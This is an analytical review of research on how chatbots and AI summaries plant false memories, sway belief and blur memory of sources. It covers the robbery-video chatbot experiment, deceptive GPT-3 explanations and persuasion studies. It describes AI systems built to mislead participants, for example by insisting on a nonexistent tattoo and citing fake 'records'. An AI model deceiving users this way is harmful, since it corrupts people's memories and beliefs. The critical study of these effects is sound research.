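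The chatbot asked one participant whether the customer at the counter got down on the ground when "the robber with the tattoo" threatened him. None of the robbers had a tattoo, and the participant wrote that they weren't sure any robber had one. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", that the tattoo might have been hard to notice, and that only a small percentage of people had observed it. On the later test, the participant answered yes to the question "Did you see one of the robbers having a tattoo?"

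All four groups took that test after another short break. It had 25 new questions, which participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five were about the suggested details, and the researchers counted any answer above 4 on these as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants took the same test.

| Group | False answers at once | Gap to control | False answers after a week | Gap to control |
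|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | | 20.4% | |
| Survey | 21.6% | 10.8 points | 29.2% | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 16.0 points | 28.4% | 8.0 points |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 25.6 points | 36.8% | 16.4 points |

On the first test, the generative chatbot group gave significantly more false answers than each of the other three groups. The scripted chatbot and survey groups did not differ significantly, so there is little sign that the police label or the chat window mattered by itself. The generative chatbot differed from the other conditions in its feedback.

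The feedback could have worked in more than one way. It often repeated the false detail, and repetition alone can strengthen a suggestion. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which false information about a filmed burglary misled people more when they encountered it three times instead of once. The feedback also included claims that the evidence supported the detail, which gave participants a reason to believe it whether or not they remembered it. The same replies might have had the same effect coming from a human interviewer, but the chatbot experiment did not include one for comparison.

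### 36.4% of answers

The 36.4% figure is a share of answers. Each participant had five chances to accept a false detail, and the 50 who talked to the generative chatbot accepted 1.82 on average. Together they gave 91 false answers out of 250, which is 36.4%.

The 36.4% figure is easily mistaken for a share of people. The abstract and the research summary published by the MIT Media Lab both refer to 36.4% of users' responses, but the paper's results section says that 36.4% of users were misled. *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, a press article that the MIT Media Lab reposted, turns the figure into "about a third of those participants" who recalled seeing the robbers arrive by car. The figure is an average over five details, so it can't show how many people accepted that particular one.

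The share of people who accepted at least one false detail must be much higher. If only a few participants had given all 91 false answers, the totals would have varied widely from person to person. The reported standard deviation, 1.24, is small enough that at least 36 of the 50 people (72%) must have given a false answer. The control group gave only 27 false answers, so at most 27 of its 50 members (54%) can have done so. Many people make at least one such mistake unprompted, so working out how many people the chatbot affected would require the actual counts for both groups.

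### What happened over the week

Chan and colleagues point out that the generative chatbot group gave about as many false answers after a week as at first, and they suggest that false memories induced by chatbots may be especially stable. But the control group's rate nearly doubled over the same week, so the gap between the groups shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points. The generative group gave 3.4 times as many false answers as the controls on the first test and 1.8 times as many on the second.

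By then, only the difference between the generative chatbot and the control group was still significant. The generative chatbot's rate was still higher than the survey's, 36.8% against 29.2%, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance with groups of about 50.

It isn't obvious why the control group got worse. Its members may have forgotten more of the video and guessed more often. They had also already taken the first test, which asked about a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. A question such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" brings a car to mind even though it doesn't presuppose one, and a week later a participant might remember the car but forget that it came from a question. Chan and colleagues also suspect source-monitoring errors.

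If the first test did mislead the control group, that group no longer shows how people would answer without having seen the false details, and 16.4 points probably underestimates the chatbot's lasting effect. A fifth group that watched the video and took the test only once, a week later, could have shown how much of the rise came from the first test.

### How sure were the people who said yes?

Chan and colleagues also report that the generative chatbot group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the control group, with average scores of 1.02 and 0.475. To get these scores, they subtracted 4 from each answer that counted as a false memory, so a hesitant yes (5 on the scale) scores 1 and "definitely yes" scores 3.

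On this scoring, every counted false memory scores at least 1. The averages for the control group (0.475), the scripted chatbot (0.811) and the survey (0.838) are all below 1, so they must include zeros from people who had no false memory. Such an average can rise because people become more confident or because more people accept a false detail.

Suppose that everyone who accepts a false detail gives it a 6, for a score of 2. If a quarter of a group accept one, the group will average 0.5, and if half do, it will average 1.0. The second group looks twice as confident, although everyone who accepted a detail was equally sure of it. The reported difference may therefore partly reflect the chatbot group giving more false answers. The same problem affects the averages after a week, which were 1.12 for the generative chatbot and 0.684 for the control group. Finding out whether the chatbot made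 people surer would require averaging the scores of the false answers alone.

### What a "yes" to the tattoo could mean

The participant who doubted the tattoo and later answered yes may have formed a false memory. The chatbot's question could have led them to imagine a tattooed robber, and by the time of the test they may have mistaken that image for part of the video.

Participants may instead have believed the chatbot without remembering any tattoo. They had watched a short video once, and what they took to be a police system then told them that its records mentioned a tattoo and that most people missed it. They could reasonably conclude that the robber had one. Or they may have had doubts but marked yes because the chatbot had treated yes as the right answer a few minutes earlier. The answer scores above 4 in every case.

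The comparison with the control group can't separate these cases, and Chan and colleagues did not ask participants where they had come across the tattoo. Zaragoza and Koshmider used a source test in 1989 and found no extra false memories of seeing the suggested details. If a source test gave the same result here, most of the 25.6-point difference would come from people who believed the chatbot or repeated what it had told them.

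### The case for false memory

Several features of the study make the researchers' interpretation plausible. All five questions about the suggested details begin with "Did you see", so a participant who remembers no tattoo should say no if they answer literally, however much they trust the police. Participants also kept giving false answers a week later, when no chatbot was there for them to please. The survey group gave twice as many false answers as the controls on the first test, even though it received no feedback on its answers. All four groups were about equally confident of true details, which suggests that the interviews did not simply make people more likely to say yes to everything.

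The argument from the questions' wording is probably the best of these, but ten of the 25 questions weaken it. They ask about the robbery without mentioning what the participant saw, for example whether it happened at night or whether any of the robbers wore glasses. A participant could easily start to read "Did you see one of the robbers having a tattoo?" as "Did one of the robbers have a tattoo?"

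The effect lasted a week, which is evidence that people weren't only being polite to the chatbot. It isn't evidence for memory over belief, since people who learn something from a source they trust usually still believe it a week later. The survey group's result doesn't favor memory either, because a misleading question gives people information even without feedback.

Some evidence counts against trust as the explanation. In a statistical model of the first test, participants' ratings of the AI's trustworthiness did not predict how many false answers they gave. People with less experience with chatbots gave more false answers, as did people with more experience with AI in general and people more interested in crime investigations.

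Research without AI suggests the same. Shao (2026), in *Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory*, ran three experiments in which people learned a short narrative and then answered an interviewer's questions, some of which contained false information. Participants thought less of interviewers who stated falsehoods outright, but they still made more errors after misinformation. Their ratings of the interviewer's competence, sociability and morality were unrelated to how accurate their memories were.

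These results make it less likely that trust explains everything, but they can't rule it out. The participant who doubted the tattoo may have had a low opinion of chatbots and a high opinion of police records, and a rating of the AI wouldn't measure that difference. Shao's result is also a correlation among people who had all met the interviewer, so it doesn't show what would happen if participants had a strong reason to reject everything the interviewer told them.

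Other research on false memory shows that counting beliefs separately from memories changes the results. In one well-known experiment, interviewers suggested to adults that they had committed a crime as teenagers, and the original analysis classified 70% as having formed a false memory. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues note that a re-analysis with different criteria classified 43% as false beliefs and 26% as false memories. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of eight such studies in which 30.4% of cases were false memories and another 23% showed some acceptance of the event.

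Participants in those studies talked about the supposed event at length, so coders could check the transcripts for signs that someone was remembering and not just agreeing. They can't do that with an answer of 6 on a seven-point scale. If the false answers the chatbot induced divided between memories and beliefs in roughly the same proportions, a large share would be beliefs.

### Did the article say that?

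Several members of the same team later studied readers. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then either do nothing more, read an AI-generated summary of it, or discuss it with a chatbot. The summary and the chatbot were each honest for some participants and misleading for others, which made five conditions of 36 people each. The articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development, and shoplifting in the United Kingdom, and the AI was a version of GPT-4o.

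Participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article (Hedrih, 2026, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). Ten of the points were in the article and five were misinformation. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" and rated their confidence.

These attribution questions are about what the article said, not whether it was right. A "yes" to one of the five false points means the participant attributed something to the article that it did not contain. This could be a source-monitoring error, a guess or an inference. A participant who was supposed to be discussing the article with the chatbot might assume that whatever the chatbot brought up came from the article.

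A participant's answer about whether a claim appeared in the shoplifting article may not match their belief in the claim. According to *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an unsigned blog post about the experiment, the misleading chatbot mentioned rumors that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for funding surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about the balance between security and privacy. A participant who believed the rumor but remembered that only the chatbot had mentioned it would correctly answer that it was not in the article, and the researchers would record no error. Another who thought the rumor was nonsense but misremembered reading it in the article would answer "yes" and count as having a false memory.

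So the count of false memories in this experiment could be higher or lower than the number of people who believed the false claims. The count is still of interest because people who wrongly think that a newspaper reported a claim have a false belief about the newspaper. They may therefore give the claim more credit, or pass it on with the newspaper's name attached.

People who used the misleading chatbot formed the most false memories of the five conditions and recognized the fewest points that really were in the article. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* reports that they had 2.92 times as many false memories as people who had only read the article. Without the baseline, it is hard to tell from this ratio how many people were affected. If the controls wrongly said "yes" to 5% of the false points, the chatbot's users would have done so for about 15%, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the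 controls did so for 20%, the figure for the chatbot's users would be about 58%, a gap of 38 points.

The effect of the misleading summary is less certain. In their abstract, Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was slight and could have been due to chance. With only 36 people per condition, the experiment could easily miss a modest effect. The experiment better supports the conclusion that the chatbot misled people more than the summary did. This may be because people process a claim more deeply when they have to respond to it. They may also have trouble distinguishing claims made in a conversation about an article from the article's own content.

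The confidence results differ from those of the robbery experiment. Hedrih reports that, among the groups that used an AI, people who talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in their memories. They were also less sure of the true points than people in the honest conditions. One would expect this if many of them had noticed differences between the article and the chatbot's statements and were no longer certain which information came from which source.

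### Images, summaries and police reports

The group's other follow-up, which the MIT Media Lab summarizes, used pictures instead of conversation. After looking at a set of images, 200 people saw either the same images again or versions that AI had edited, animated or both. Those who saw AI-generated videos of edited images had 2.05 times as many false recollections as those who saw the originals twice. If only the edited version shows a woman smiling, a participant who says she smiled in the original did see her smile, but in the later picture. This is closer to a pure confusion of sources than anything in the robbery experiment, where participants never saw a tattoo.

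In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and then gave them an accurate or misleading AI-generated summary. On a recognition test, people were right 84% of the time after an accurate summary and 45% of the time after a misleading one, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

The 39-point gap is large, but part of it is probably there because the accurate summaries helped, as the accurate question about the stop sign did. A group that read no summary would show how much of the gap the misleading summary caused. Some participants may also simply have trusted the summary.

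Kohno also examined the errors language models make when summarizing videos. The errors were often omissions of critical details, and most of the summaries left out the central event. Omissions can distort what a witness reports, but they give the witness no false detail to repeat, so a test that counts how often people accept false details would not detect them.

Police officers use AI to draft incident reports. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested how errors in such a report affect readers who know the facts. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, and some were given a version that contained misinformation. The misinformation impaired their memory and also changed how they perceived the incident, especially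 if they strongly identified with the police.

The change in perception is the more useful finding for studying belief, because a participant who remembers a claim from the report but doesn't accept it has no particular reason to see the incident differently. The change therefore suggests that at least some participants believed the report, although they may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The role of identification with the police would fit an explanation based on trust. Having participants actively look for errors, or watch body-camera footage, largely prevented the effects.

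In a smaller study, *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people watch a 36-second video of a robbery and write a witness statement with the help of GPT, either in its default form or with prompts based on a protocol for interviewing witnesses. Some users of the default version asked it for details they might have missed, which invites suggestion. These users also judged the intruder more harshly than those with the guided version. But every participant used GPT, so the study can't show whether people would have remembered the robbery better without it.

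A chatbot interview doesn't have to damage testimony. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) found that people remembered more in a later interview with a person if they had first given an account to the researchers' chatbot, which asked a standard set of brief questions. The harm in the robbery experiment probably came from the false details and the feedback, not from being questioned by a machine.

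### Adding a source test or a warning

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the robbery experiment that asks participants where each detail came from. Studies that didn't involve AI suggest that such a test would be practical and that some of the effect might remain. In *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event*, participants took recall, recognition and source tests on the same event, and on all three they did worse on details they had been misled about.

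Researchers could also warn participants before the test that the chatbot had made mistakes, as Lindsay did with the narrative, to discourage answers based on trust or helpfulness. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which warnings given after misinformation cut its effect by nearly half on average, although they removed it entirely in some studies and had no effect in others. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, Smołka and Rubínová (2026) found that such a warning made people less likely to endorse misinformation on a recognition test. Their 309 participants had watched four similar videos, which makes it easy to mix up which video a detail came from.

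If a warning halved the immediate gap in the robbery experiment, about 13 of the 25.6 points would remain, and false memories would be a more plausible explanation for that remainder than for the full gap. Some of the people who accounted for the other 13 points would still have been deceived at first, believing in the tattoo until the researcher told them not to trust the chatbot. Outside the laboratory, people often get no such warning.

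## Deceptive AI explanations and ratings of truth

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked people whether they thought a series of claims were true, whereas researchers in the chatbot experiments on false memory asked people what they had seen in a video or read in an article.

Each of the 1,192 participants, all US citizens, judged 20 statements. About half judged news headlines, such as one reporting that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it. The others judged trivia, such as the claim that the black box in a plane is black. Participants moved a slider between 1 (definitely false) and 5 (definitely true) to answer the question "Do you think the statement in the grey box is true or false?"

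An AI system then gave its own verdict, and participants could revise their rating. The verdict was on screen while they did so, and the slider started at their first answer. About half of the verdicts were deceptive, meaning that the AI called a false statement true or a true one false. Every participant received both honest and deceptive verdicts. Some saw only the verdict, such as "This is TRUE", while others also saw an explanation. The deceptive explanation for the black box was that its corrosion-proof paint is commonly known as matte black. (Black boxes are orange.)

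The explanations came from GPT-3, a model now several generations out of date. The researchers generated several explanations for each statement and kept ones that were relevant and had little repetition, to test deceptive explanations at their best. Participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

### How far the ratings moved

The table shows average ratings after the verdict, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' regression model.

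| Statement and feedback | Honest AI | Deceptive AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, verdict only | 1.68 | 2.39 | +0.71 |
| False headline, with explanation | 1.61 | 2.64 | +1.03 |
| True headline, verdict only | 3.62 | 2.61 | −1.01 |
| True headline, with explanation | 3.77 | 2.36 | −1.41 |
| False trivia, verdict only | 2.29 | 3.48 | +1.19 |
| False trivia, with explanation | 2.27 | 3.47 | +1.20 |
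| True trivia, verdict only | 3.81 | 2.43 | −1.38 |
| True trivia, with explanation | 3.90 | 2.25 | −1.65 |

A deceptive verdict changed ratings of headlines even without an explanation, and adding an explanation increased the effect by 0.32 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. After deceptive explanations, participants gave false headlines slightly higher truth ratings than true ones. But the average rating for false headlines was below 3, the scale's midpoint, so participants on the whole still leaned toward calling them false.

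Danry and colleagues report larger effects for true headlines, 1.72 for the verdict and a further 0.72 for the explanation. These figures measure how much deception narrowed the gap in belief between true and false headlines. The 1.72 is the sum of a 1.01 fall for true headlines and a 0.71 rise for false ones, so it overstates how far belief in true headlines fell.

With trivia, the bare verdict had a bigger effect than with headlines, and adding explanations had no significant further effect. The researchers suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less convincing. They left the trivia participants out of the published paper's main results.

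All of these differences compare deceptive feedback with honest feedback, so each partly reflects honest feedback making people more accurate. The harm from deception is better measured by how far deceptive feedback moved people from their initial ratings. On average, honest explanations changed ratings of false headlines by 0.39 points and deceptive ones changed them by 0.68. If nearly everyone who changed their rating moved toward the AI's verdict, the average rating of false headlines started at about 2.0, and deceptive explanations raised it by about 0.7 points, not 1.03.

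Danry and colleagues conclude from these changes that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. That may be true, but the scale also left more room for ratings to change after deceptive explanations. Someone who rates a false headline at 2 can lower the rating by only 1 point after an honest explanation but can raise it by 3 after a deceptive one.

### Explanations that don't support the verdict

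The researchers also classified explanations as logically valid or invalid. An explanation is valid if the verdict must be correct whenever the explanation is true. One false headline said that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the AI supported it by saying he had been honored for research on HIV. This explanation is invalid, since someone can be honored for research without winning that prize.

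The preprint describes the effect of invalid explanations as an increase in belief in one place and a decrease in another. The 2025 published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, makes clear that it was a decrease. Invalid deceptive explanations of false headlines had an effect 0.35 points smaller than valid ones. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

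In Danry and colleagues' model, the difference between deceptive and honest feedback shrinks from 0.92 to 0.57 when the explanation is invalid, so more than half of it remains. This seems to contradict their discussion, where they say they found no effect of invalid explanations on belief in false headlines.

The headlines themselves may also explain some of the decrease. Each of the 11 false headlines had only one deceptive explanation, and the explanations were logically valid for four headlines and invalid for seven. The seven included reports that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay and that the Biden administration had begged Trump for nuclear command codes. Readers could easily doubt these reports without noticing any flaw in the AI's logic.

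### What truth ratings add

Because the question is about the world, participants who think the AI is wrong can leave the slider where it is. Owen, who remembers what the assistant said about the tap water but doesn't believe it, could rate the claim at 1 without denying that the assistant made it. He would have less reason to treat the question as a test of what he had read.

The first rating also gives each participant a personal baseline, which a control group can't provide. Someone who already thought Musk had made the offer might start at 4, and only a further rise would count as an effect of the AI. The slider also records changes in confidence.

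An average change still doesn't show how many people changed their minds. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes a belief switch, in which someone reverses their stance after reading an AI's response, from a belief shift, which is the size and direction of the change in their belief. If the average rating of a false headline rises from 2.0 to 2.6, everyone may have moved up by 0.6 and still think it is probably false, or one person in five may have gone from 2 to 5 while the rest did not change. A deception-harm estimate that counted people who ended up believing the headline would be zero in the first case and 20% in the second.

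### Believing the AI or deferring to it for now

Suppose a participant moves the slider from 2 to 4 after the AI says that Musk did offer to buy Facebook. The explanation may have convinced her, in which case she will probably still believe the claim next week. Or she may have no idea whether Musk made the offer and be deferring to the AI because its answer is the best guess available. In that case, she might go back to 2 if someone asked her the next day without showing her the AI's answer.

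She may also be complying without believing the AI. The researchers have just shown her a verdict and asked, "Would you like to revise your estimate", which could suggest they expect her to. This is a demand characteristic in Orne's sense. The preset slider probably reduces compliance a little, because leaving it alone takes no effort.

Some of the results suggest that people deferred to the AI. Among participants who saw only verdicts, those who trusted the AI more also followed its deceptive verdicts more. For false headlines, the effect was about 0.35 points larger with each standard deviation increase in trust. However, Danry and colleagues measured trust after the task, so people may have rated the AI as trustworthy because they had just followed it. The trivia results also suggest deference, since a bare "TRUE" gives people no reason to change their minds except that the AI said it.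 With headlines, the explanations had an effect of their own, so their content probably persuaded some people.

Deference and belief overlap. Most people who believe that Monaco is smaller than France learned it from a source they trusted and never checked it. Likewise, a participant who accepts the AI's answer on trust and still accepts it a month later believes it in the ordinary sense. Researchers therefore need to know whether she keeps the answer once the AI is gone, and they can only find out by asking her again.

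Danry and colleagues did not question participants again later, and they acknowledge that their study mainly captured short-term effects. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports the same limitation. Its 1,035 participants rated their beliefs immediately after talking to a manipulative chatbot. The researchers used distractor questions to reduce short-term influences, but they could not say whether they had measured "durable attitude revision or transient compliance". *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared AI and human persuaders who argued for true or false answers, but it also had no later test.

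One obstacle is ethical, because researchers can't find out whether a false belief lasts a month without leaving people misinformed for a month. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. After participants gave their final ratings, the researchers told the deceived participants that the AI had misled them, and the AI corrected its false claims in a second conversation. Any later test would also have measured the effect of the correction.

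### Asking again after a delay

The best evidence on how long AI persuasion lasts comes from political opinions, which researchers can leave in place more easily than false beliefs. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss UK policy proposals with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 of them rated it again.

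Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), retested people sooner, after one month, and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

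Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a change lasting for months is hard to explain as inattention or as participants telling researchers what they want to hear. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it leaves the other 11 points unexplained. Some participants may never have changed their minds, while others may have been persuaded and then forgotten the arguments or heard better ones. The follow-up was also not preregistered, and the true lasting effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

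The AI's effect lasted at least as well as that of human persuaders, so the comparison gives little sign that people were only deferring to a machine. But the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. People who know an answer comes from an AI may be more or less likely to defer to it.

If belief in Danry and colleagues' false headlines faded as political opinions did in the one-month study, the rise of about 0.7 points would shrink to between 0.2 and 0.3. This estimate is rough because reading a short explanation is very different from having a conversation of several minutes, and because people can look up whether a headline is true but not whether a policy is good.

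Researchers could learn more by asking twice, once a few minutes after the AI's answer has disappeared and again some weeks later. A sharp drop in the answer's influence within minutes would suggest deference or compliance, while a slow decline would look more like forgetting. They would also need a control group that saw the same headlines without the AI's verdict, because people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before.

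A change that fades can still do harm if people act on it first. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new bonus and could no longer detect any effect, but the charity had already received the first donations. A deceptive fundraiser could likewise collect money from people whose false beliefs last only ten minutes.

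Researchers can also rule out mere repetition by asking later about something the AI never discussed. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, had an AI argue against conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who had chatted about something else.

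A second assassination attempt on Trump occurred two months after the first. Participants whom the AI had argued with were less likely to think that the truth about it would be hidden from most people, with roughly half the odds of the others. The conversations took place before the second attempt, so these participants could not have been repeating what the AI said about it. After the Kirk experiment, however, Costello and colleagues found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan, although general conspiracy beliefs were about 3 points lower. Some influence may therefore carry over to new events, but these follow-ups do not show how much of the original change lasted.

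*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a delayed test of factual beliefs. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. When people started out wrong, they changed their answer in 81% of conversations. Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help.

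At the end of each session, participants judged a new set of news items without the chatbot, and their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items might explain part of the decline. But the decline is what one would expect if people had been relying on the chatbot's answers without learning how to reach them.

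In the second and third sessions, Rani and colleagues also showed participants two items from the previous session, this time without the chatbot. They left the answers to these items out of their analysis because they wanted to measure skill on new items. Those answers could help show whether people still held the views that the chatbot had argued for in the session two weeks before.

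## Memory for whether an AI or a person was the source

Asking people weeks later whether a claim is true shows whether they still accept it, but not whether they got it from an AI. An attribution question, such as "Did the assistant tell you that the water failed a test?", can show this only if people remember the source, and two studies from the same conference in April 2026 suggest that they often don't.

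### Trivia from six websites

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether people keep track of AI sources when nobody tells them to. The 101 native German speakers who took part imagined that they were looking things up online for a pub quiz. They first read short descriptions of six websites. Three, like ChatGPT, had content written by AI, and three, like online encyclopedias, had content written by people. The researchers chose the sites using a pilot study and did not mention this division to participants.

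Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. Most people would not have known whether the statements were true. After an unrelated task, participants took an unannounced test that mixed the 84 statements with 42 new ones. For each statement, they either said it was new or chose the website where they thought they had seen it.

### How a processing tree separates memory from guessing

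Raw scores on such a test are hard to interpret because they mix memory with guessing. In Metzger and colleagues' example, someone reads on ChatGPT that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts and later credits the statement to Gemini. She may have remembered that the source was an AI but forgotten which one, and so picked one of the AI sites. Or she may have remembered nothing about the source and guessed. *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* points out that people's expectations affect memory and guessing differently.

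Researchers therefore use a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that treats each answer as the end of a path with several forks. Each fork has a probability. For a statement from ChatGPT, the path runs as follows:

1. The participant either recognizes the statement or doesn't. If she doesn't, she guesses whether it is old or new, and if she guesses "old" she also has to guess a website.
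2. If she recognizes the statement, she may remember the website, in which case she answers "ChatGPT".
3. If she has forgotten the website, she may still remember that it was an AI site. She then picks one of the three AI sites and is right a third of the time.
4. If she has forgotten that too, she guesses whether the site was AI-written or human-written, and then picks one.

Nobody can observe these forks, so researchers look for the probabilities that best reproduce how often participants gave each answer. New statements help measure guessing, because they have no source to remember. Wrong answers about old statements show how often participants remember only the category.

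Suppose a participant recognizes 100 statements from AI sites but doesn't remember which website any of them came from, and her guesses favor neither category. If she has also forgotten the category of every statement, she will attribute about 50 to AI sites and 50 to human-written ones. If she remembers the category of 40 statements, she will attribute those 40 and about half of the other 60 to AI sites, for a split of about 70 to 30. From that split, a researcher can estimate the probability of remembering the category at 0.40.

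### What the participants remembered

| Probability of | AI-written sites | Human-written sites |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a statement | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Remembering its website, if they recognized it | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Remembering its category, if they had forgotten the website | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Participants remembered the statements well but barely remembered their sources. The estimate of source memory did not differ significantly from zero for the AI category, and was small but significant for the human category. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.05, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

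The tree model's estimates imply that, of every 100 statements from AI sites, participants would attribute about 45 to an AI site and 43 to a human-written one, and call the other 12 new. They would also attribute about 39 of every 100 statements from human-written sites to an AI site, so a "yes" to "Did you read this on an AI site?" would be very weak evidence that the statement came from one.

Metzger and colleagues caution that participants may not have paid attention to sources, since they barely remembered the individual websites either. Someone preparing for a quiz needs the facts and has little reason to remember which site they came from. If that explains the result, the problem isn't particular to AI, because people forget most sources they had no reason to notice.

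People remember some categories of source better than others. *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory* used a similar tree model for negative, neutral and positive sources and found better memory for the emotional ones. People reading about volleyball may not have cared whether a website used AI.

The experiment also differed from most chatbot use because participants looked at screenshots and never asked their own questions. Someone who typed a worried question about her tap water would probably remember more about the exchange. On the other hand, participants took the test in the same session in which they saw the statements, and people usually have to remember a source for much longer.

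### Ideas from a chatbot, a week later

Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people from the United Kingdom and the United States work with a chatbot, and tested them about a week later. Each participant received eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They came up with five ideas of a few words each for every problem, then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas.

Participants alternated between working alone and using the chatbot, first for the ideas and then for the sentences. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste its text and could delete words but not type new ones. When participants worked alone, the researchers locked the chatbot and disabled pasting. These controls gave the researchers a record of the true source of every idea and sentence.

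In the second session, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones, but did not see the original ideas again. If they remembered working on a solution, they said whether they had come up with the underlying idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the sentence. Fewer than one in ten had guessed beforehand that the session would test their memory.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
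|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model. Zindulka and colleagues report lower overall rates than the table suggests, at 65.8% for ideas and 72.8% for sentences.

When participants had put an AI's idea into their own words, they later attributed it correctly only 37.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, and claimed it as their own about 62% of the time. In terms of the source-monitoring framework, they confused an outside source with their own thinking. A resident who explains to a neighbor, in her own words, why the water must have failed its test could make the same mistake.

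Zindulka and colleagues conclude that mixed work impairs memory and that people remember sources better if they use AI throughout or not at all. However, participants could see the sentence but not the idea, so they may have inferred the idea's source from the sentence, which would also fit the figures.

The share of "with AI" answers about the ideas supports this. For participants' own ideas, it rose from 7.6% when they had written the sentence alone to 36.0% when the chatbot had written it. For the chatbot's ideas, it rose from 37.7% to 79.3%. Who wrote the sentence therefore changed the share by 28 to 42 percentage points, almost as much as who came up with the idea (30 to 43 points).

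Someone who remembers nothing about an idea, but assumes it came from the same source as the sentence, will be right exactly when the two sources match. The 79.3% for work done entirely with AI therefore probably overstates how well people remembered getting an idea from the chatbot.

Using a processing tree model, Zindulka and colleagues also estimated that participants who recognized an item knew its source without guessing 39% of the time for ideas and 62% for sentences. When participants guessed, they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the AI with the sentences. The model did not fully explain the dependence between answers, so the researchers treat these figures as averages over many items.

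People can work out a source from its style without remembering it. More than half of the participants said that tone, grammar, length or British and American usage sometimes helped them decide. Zindulka and colleagues doubt that such cues explain much, because people usually identify AI-written text correctly only 50% to 55% of the time. But people know their own style better than a stranger's, and a British participant might well notice American spelling in a sentence that was supposed to be hers.

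### Confident answers and false recognition

At the end of the test, participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. On average, they overestimated by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, so someone who had been right about 40 ideas would have expected a score of about 45.

Participants' confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to their accuracy. For ideas they had developed alone, they were right 92.4% of the time and rated their confidence at 85 out of 100. For AI ideas they had put into their own words, they were right only 37.7% of the time but still rated their confidence at 80. When the idea and the sentence had different sources, they were barely more confident in their correct answers about the idea than in their wrong ones. Researchers therefore can't solve the problem by counting only confident answers to an attribution question.

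Participants also claimed to remember working on about 27% of the sentences they had never seen. The figure was 39% for new sentences about a problem they knew, although the researchers had tried to make these sentences distinctive, as in a proposal to clean the oceans with genetically modified "bio-magnetic kelp". Some people will likewise say that an AI made a claim when it didn't, so an attribution question needs to include claims the AI never made for comparison.

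### Whether labels help people remember

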